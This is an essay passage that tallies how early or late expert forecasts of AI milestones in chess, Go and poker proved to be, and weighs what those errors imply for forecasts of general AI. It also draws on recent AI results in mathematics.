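A forecaster who said "ten years" about chess every year for the forty years before the computer won would look like an optimist over all forty forecasts, with an average ratio of about 1.6, but like a pessimist over the last ten, with an average of about 0.45. Quoting Simon from the start of the wait for chess and Coulom from the end of the wait for Go makes much the same comparison, so it gives little evidence about whether experts became more cautious in between.

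A fair count would compare forecasts made a similar length of time before their milestones, or use answers to the same question, asked at regular intervals from the start. Nobody asked such a question regularly about chess or Go.

### Milestones that haven't arrived

Chess, Go and poker are also all games that computers have won. Counting only such games leaves out every forecast whose deadline has passed with the milestone still unmet, and all of those forecasts were too early. One example is the 2016 survey's date of 2019 for Angry Birds, which Levermore judged had passed without the milestone being met.

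By 2012, when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, fifteen forecasts of human-level AI had failed, all by being too early, since human-level AI had not arrived. Those fifteen had placed AI about as far ahead as the other forecasts did, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that newer forecasts might suffer from the same errors. This is fairly weak evidence, because the only difference between the failed forecasts and the rest may be their age. A twenty-year forecast made in 1960 had failed by 2012, while one made in 2000 had not yet come due.

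An unresolved forecast can still be counted, because its error ratio already has a minimum. Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years is still unfulfilled after 66 years, so its ratio is at least 3.3 and rising. Someone who in 2000 forecast general AI for 2100 has a ratio of at least 0.26. Once the minimum passes 1, the forecast was too early. Until then, it could prove too early, too late or exactly right.

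Medical researchers handle patients who are still alive at the end of a trial in much the same way. They know only that each patient survived *at least* so many months, and they include this in the estimate instead of leaving those patients out. A count of AI forecasts could use the same statistical methods if its list included unresolved forecasts.

### Counting by the rule

At least 18 forecasts about chess, Go and poker pass the rule. "Close" here means a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, which allows equal errors in both directions on a log scale:

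| Game | Too early | Right or close | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Simon and Newell (1957), Newborn (1982), Valvo (1982), Berliner (1989) | The Spracklens (1982), McCarthy (1989), Kurzweil (1990) | Thompson (1981), de Groot (1986), Edmonton median (1989), Kasparov (1989) |
| Go | None | Allis (1994), Hsu (2007), Yamashita (2011) | Coulom (2014) |
| Poker | None | Bowling, Sandholm and Les (all 2015) | None |
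| Total | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Four of the forecasts in the table were too early and five were too late, so the errors were split almost evenly. Of the forecasts that have a ratio, Simon and Newell's was the furthest too early and Coulom's the furthest too late. Few others were nearly as far off in either direction.

The nine forecasts in the middle column make experts look better at forecasting than they were. McCarthy, Kurzweil and Sandholm each gave only a latest date and Allis only an earliest one, which is much easier to get right than a single year. The poker forecasts came only 20 months before Libratus won. That leaves three forecasts, by Hsu, Yamashita and the Spracklens, that named a time well in advance and were close. The Spracklens, who wrote the chess program Sargon, forecast fifteen years in 1982.

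Outsiders' forecasts, counted separately, were more often too late, by seven to four. The seven include Piet Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go and Bostrom's forecast of ten. But seven of the eleven outsiders come from the 1993 chess thread, where a forecast was unlikely to be very wrong unless it was too late.

This count is less sensitive to any single forecast than the average of eight ratios, since dropping one changes a total by only one. It still depends on the date of the milestone. Suppose we apply a stricter standard and say computers became the best chess players in 2006, but keep 1997 for McCarthy and Kurzweil because they predicted only a defeat. The chess forecasts then go from four too early and four too late to six too early and two too late. The two late forecasts are from de Groot and Kasparov, who had said "never".

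The count also depends on which forecasts have survived. Eleven of the 18 are about chess, which newspapers and magazines covered for decades. Go programmers in the 1990s and 2000s must have had opinions about when they would succeed, but hardly any are on record with a date. Finding twenty more dated forecasts could completely change the row for Go.

### How many separate cases are there?

The eighteen forecasts provide less evidence than eighteen independent ones would, because forecasts of the same game share one outcome. At a North American computer chess championship in 1982, Monty Newborn said a program could be world champion within five years, Valvo said ten, the Spracklens fifteen and Thompson more than twenty, while others said it would never happen. The most common view was around 2000. One match in 1997 settled all of these forecasts. If Kasparov had won the last game and the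 milestone had come several years later, all of their ratios would have been higher.

The same applies to Go. If DeepMind hadn't worked on the game and the win had come in 2020, Coulom's ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.2, and Yamashita's would be 2.25 instead of 1.25. Coulom would look a bit cautious and Yamashita badly over-optimistic, even though their forecasts would not have changed.

Ignoring this makes the average look more certain than it is. If the eight ratios in the first table were independent and chosen at random, the usual calculation would give a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 1.8 for the true average. Even that interval would allow for forecasts being much too late or much too early on average, and the real one must be wider.

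Averaging within each game first is fairer. The five chess ratios in that table average 0.97, because Simon and Berliner's errors almost exactly cancel Thompson's and Hyatt's. The three Go ratios average 0.37. The average across the two games, 0.67, therefore combines one game where the errors balanced with another where the forecast dates were mostly too late. One of the two outcomes also depended on a single company deciding to try. Poker adds a third case, but hardly any forecasts made well in advance.

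## Do these errors favour short timelines, long timelines or neither?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and answered other questions, including when AI would become very capable. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the arguments the forecasters' teams wrote down. One reason they gave for expecting very capable AI later was that "the forecasting track record on advanced AI is poor".

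The game forecasts missed in both directions, which is a reason to be less sure of any date for AI. A poor record would support later dates only if most of the forecasts had been too early.

### Correcting for past optimism

The best argument for later dates rests on old forecasts of general AI rather than on games. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed every human mind in about 1994, give or take ten years, and the dates in both forecasts have passed.

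A survey from 1972 is better evidence than one man's guesses, because it collected its forecasts in advance. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. The fifty years ended in 2022, so nearly six in ten of the forecasts were too early, including the median.

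But nobody can say how much too early the survey's forecast was until general AI arrives. Assuming a median answer of about 40 years, the survey's error ratio will be 1.45 if general AI arrives in 2030 and 3.2 if it arrives in 2100. Anyone using the survey to correct today's forecasts therefore has to assume a date for general AI, which is what they are trying to estimate.

Muehlhauser also found that the early hype was real but that people exaggerate it. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could travel about the moon for months.

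Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he still expected people to have jobs. He said they would keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant general AI. This seems a little generous, because people could keep those jobs even if machines were able to do them, as long as the machines were more useful elsewhere. The prediction failed on either reading.

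Most early AI papers gave no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Some people were openly unconvinced, including John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, who heard McCarthy and Minsky at a 1961 panel and replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Experts became more careful after about 1973. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser studied has only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, during a boom in commercial AI, to warn colleagues against promising too much. If forecasters have already learned from the mistakes of the 1960s, correcting their forecasts further could make the dates too late. The San Francisco audience of 2012 may have made this mistake about Go.

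This reply is more convincing for academics than for the heads of AI companies, who need to impress investors. Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts were slightly too early. Developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. This is a better reason to discount their forecasts than Simon's statements about chess, although it is based on short forecasts and may not hold for longer ones.

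### Correcting for past pessimism

People who argue for earlier dates can explain the error as well as give examples of it. Experts base their forecasts on the methods and budgets they know, and then somebody invents a better method or spends far more money.

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives several examples. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table left out answering questions, writing programs, generating images and doing mathematics, which were among AI's most important abilities nine years later. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away.

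Investment can change just as abruptly. In a companion study, Muehlhauser (2016) cites Stuart Russell's point that once AI products make money, even small improvements are worth paying for. Russell thought industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

According to AI Impacts, AI researchers' expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The surveys were fourteen months apart, so at least one of them must have been badly wrong.

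Some Go forecasts were too late, but a general correction towards earlier dates would have made Hsu's and Yamashita's, which were close, less accurate. New methods and money also don't always arrive. Chess researchers waited decades for a shortcut, and IBM dropped its AI work within two years of Simon's talk.

Forecasters also know more about investment today. Rémi Coulom could not have known in 2014 how much DeepMind would put into Go, whereas anyone forecasting general AI now can see that several very rich companies are trying to build it. These forecasters would be surprised by investment in the same way only if it were even higher than they already expect.

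Recent scorecards differ on the direction of the error, mostly because they score different people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, one had come true and four were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked mainly at panels and surveys and found their forecasts mostly too late. Both results can be right, because bold predictions get more attention.

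Todd's evidence is more informative about typical forecasters, but it doesn't show that all their forecasts were too late. They underestimated benchmark scores, AI's progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue. But most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. An AI timeline is a forecast about work, so their accuracy about GDP and employment matters at least as much as their errors about benchmarks.

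### Widening the range without moving the middle

Someone who finds neither correction convincing can keep the same median date but be less sure of it. Good's 1959 forecast is a convenient example because he gave both a middle value and a spread.

A *log-normal* forecast treats errors as multiples: the wait is as likely to be at least twice the median as at most half of it. If the median is 20 years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

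Φ(ln(t / 20) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Good's factor of 1½ corresponds to a σ of about 0.4. The errors of the eight game forecasts had a σ of 1.2, or a factor of 3.3.

| | σ = 0.4 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 0.03% | 12% |
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 4% | 28% |
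| Chance of more than 40 years | 4% | 28% |
| Chance of more than 60 years | 0.3% | 18% |
| Most likely wait (the curve's peak) | 17 years | 5 years |
| Median wait | 20 years | 20 years |
| Mean wait | 22 years | 41 years |

By 2019, sixty years after Good's forecast, nobody had built his machine. With the narrow range, he would have given this only a 0.3% chance, though he added that his guess applied only if the work took less than a century. With the wide range, such a long wait would have been unlikely but not remarkable.

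Both sides can cite this result. People who worry that AI will arrive soon can point out that the chance of arrival within five years has risen from negligible to about one in eight, which is plenty to justify preparing for it, while those who expect a long wait can cite the 18% chance of more than 60 years. Someone could also quote the wide forecast as "about five years" (its peak), "20 years" (its median) or "41 years" (its mean).

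Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the scenario its creators thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast. Comparing its dates with a survey's median makes its creators and the survey's respondents seem further apart than they are.

Whether a forecaster should widen their range depends on how wide it already is. In 2016 Muehlhauser put a 70% chance on general AI arriving in 10 to 120 years. For a log-normal forecast, that range implies a σ of 1.2, the same as the game errors, so widening it because of them would count them twice. McCarthy liked to say that AI would take "four to 400 years", and even that has a σ of only 1.4 if treated as a 90% range.

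The 2022 superforecasters were much more confident. Their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, which implies a σ of about 0.6. Doubling σ to 1.2 would raise the chance of advanced AI before 2035 from 5% to about 19%.

The figure of 1.2 is uncertain because it comes from only eight forecasts. The median of a good survey should usually be less wrong than one person's guess, as it was for chess in 1989. But the case for *some* widening is stronger than the case for either correction, because it doesn't depend on which way the average game forecast erred.

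Wide ranges can also explain why forecast dates keep slipping, which makes forecasters look foolish. Muehlhauser noticed that the median published forecast of general AI had been moving later by about a year every year. If five years pass without general AI, the median remaining wait is 15 years under the narrow forecast in the table, but 19 under the wide one. With the wide forecast, the median date moves back almost as fast as time passes, even though the forecaster is updating correctly.

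### Can a game stand in for general AI?

Some early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and they expected to apply the same principles to everything else. If they had been right, Simon's chess forecast would also have been a forecast of general AI. But when Deep Blue became the best chess player in the world, it couldn't do anything else.

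Forecasts about games also have a clear endpoint. Even for chess, the dispute over when computers overtook people is only between 1997 and 2006. For general AI, the choice of definition can move the date by decades. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance by 2060 to "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test (convincing a judge that it is human), answer difficult questions, solve programming problems and learn one hard Atari game. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace human workers or transform the economy as deeply.

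The dates of game milestones also depend on who decides to invest, as Go showed. The timing of general AI depends less on any single company's interest, since many are working on it. But a financial crash or a new law could slow all of them at once.

These objections are good reasons not to assume that forecasts of AI timelines err in the same direction as the game forecasts. They are weaker objections to giving a wide range of timelines. People who knew chess and Go well, and were forecasting an event that everyone would recognise, could still be wrong by a factor of three or more. Forecasts of something vaguer are probably not much more precise.

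### Should forecasters trust trends instead?

Brundage concluded from Go that forecasters should prefer models to intuition, and there is evidence for this outside games. Muehlhauser cites Mullins's 2012 review of past technology forecasts, which suggested that extrapolating measured trends usually beats expert judgement.

The game examples are less persuasive because it is easy to pick the successful trends afterwards. Anyone who remembers Yamashita's trend line for Go but forgets Hearn's calculation will overestimate how well trends predict progress.

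The same thing could easily happen with general AI. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in computer hardware, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. If it arrives then, people will cite him as proof that extrapolating trends works. But similar calculations that Muehlhauser collected in 2016 gave dates from about 2019 to 2087, depending on their assumptions about the brain and the cost of hardware. Muehlhauser gave all of them very little weight, partly because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude.

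Forecasters also have to decide which trend to extend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last or return to the earlier one. Todd often forecast a pace between the two, which turned out to be too slow. In hindsight, extending the faster trend seems the obvious choice.

Even careful trend forecasts contain a good deal of judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, rely heavily on the evaluator METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete at a given success rate. They forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

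The change came partly from data showing that task lengths were doubling faster than Kokotajlo had thought. But Kokotajlo also shortened the task that AI would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had been so impressive. If task lengths double every four months, this alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Erdil argues that extrapolating trends works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all, because there is nothing to extrapolate. By 2011 Go was in the first group. General AI includes tasks from both groups, so even a good trend covers only part of the forecast.

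### Where the debate stands in late 2026

Predicted dates for general AI now range from next year to the middle of the century. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis said he expected it within two to three years, having said three to five earlier that year. Kanchwala reports the change in *'It's Soon'* but warns that other outlets give different figures for his earlier prediction. In November, Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that some experts thought even *superintelligent* AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

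Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares three other forecasts and points out that one of them, "AGI 2027", is undefined. It comes last in the State of AI Report's latest list of predictions, with no explanation of what would count. The report graded two of its previous ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

| Forecast made | By | What would count | Date |
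|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | State of AI Report | Not defined | 2027 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its AI coders | Mid 2028 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | A system with all human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters | Beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |

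The errors in past game forecasts are large enough to make Hassabis's AI forecast later than LEAP's. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by Simon's error ratio of 4 gives a date between 2034 and 2038, while multiplying LEAP's 24 years by Coulom's ratio of 0.2 gives about 2031.

The recent results in mathematics are probably better evidence than either game. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 21 months after the December 2024 survey in which researchers' median forecast was about 30 years. The error ratio is 0.06, a much larger error than Coulom's. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted AI's progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

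In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models. djbinder thinks the closest comparison for mathematicians' shock may be what Go professionals went through after AlphaGo.

An important difference for AI timelines is that AlphaGo could only play Go, while the models behind these proofs are much more general and belong to the line of development that companies hope will lead to general AI. The mistaken forecast also came from a large survey, so nobody can dismiss it as one expert's careless remark.

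Even so, the headline results are selected from a larger set of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and got results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of those results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. This is astonishing by the standards of 2024, but the model still failed on about nine problems in ten.

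Mathematics also resembles games in that a proof is right or wrong and a computer can often check it, which makes it easier to train a model by trial and error. Much human work has no such test. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them.

A forecaster who has to choose should therefore give more weight to the evidence from mathematics than to Go, and use it mainly to predict earlier dates for work whose results are easy to check. For the rest of the economy, AI's effect on employment and output so far is a better guide. That effect is still very small, so people who expect long timelines also have better evidence to cite than Simon's forecast about chess.
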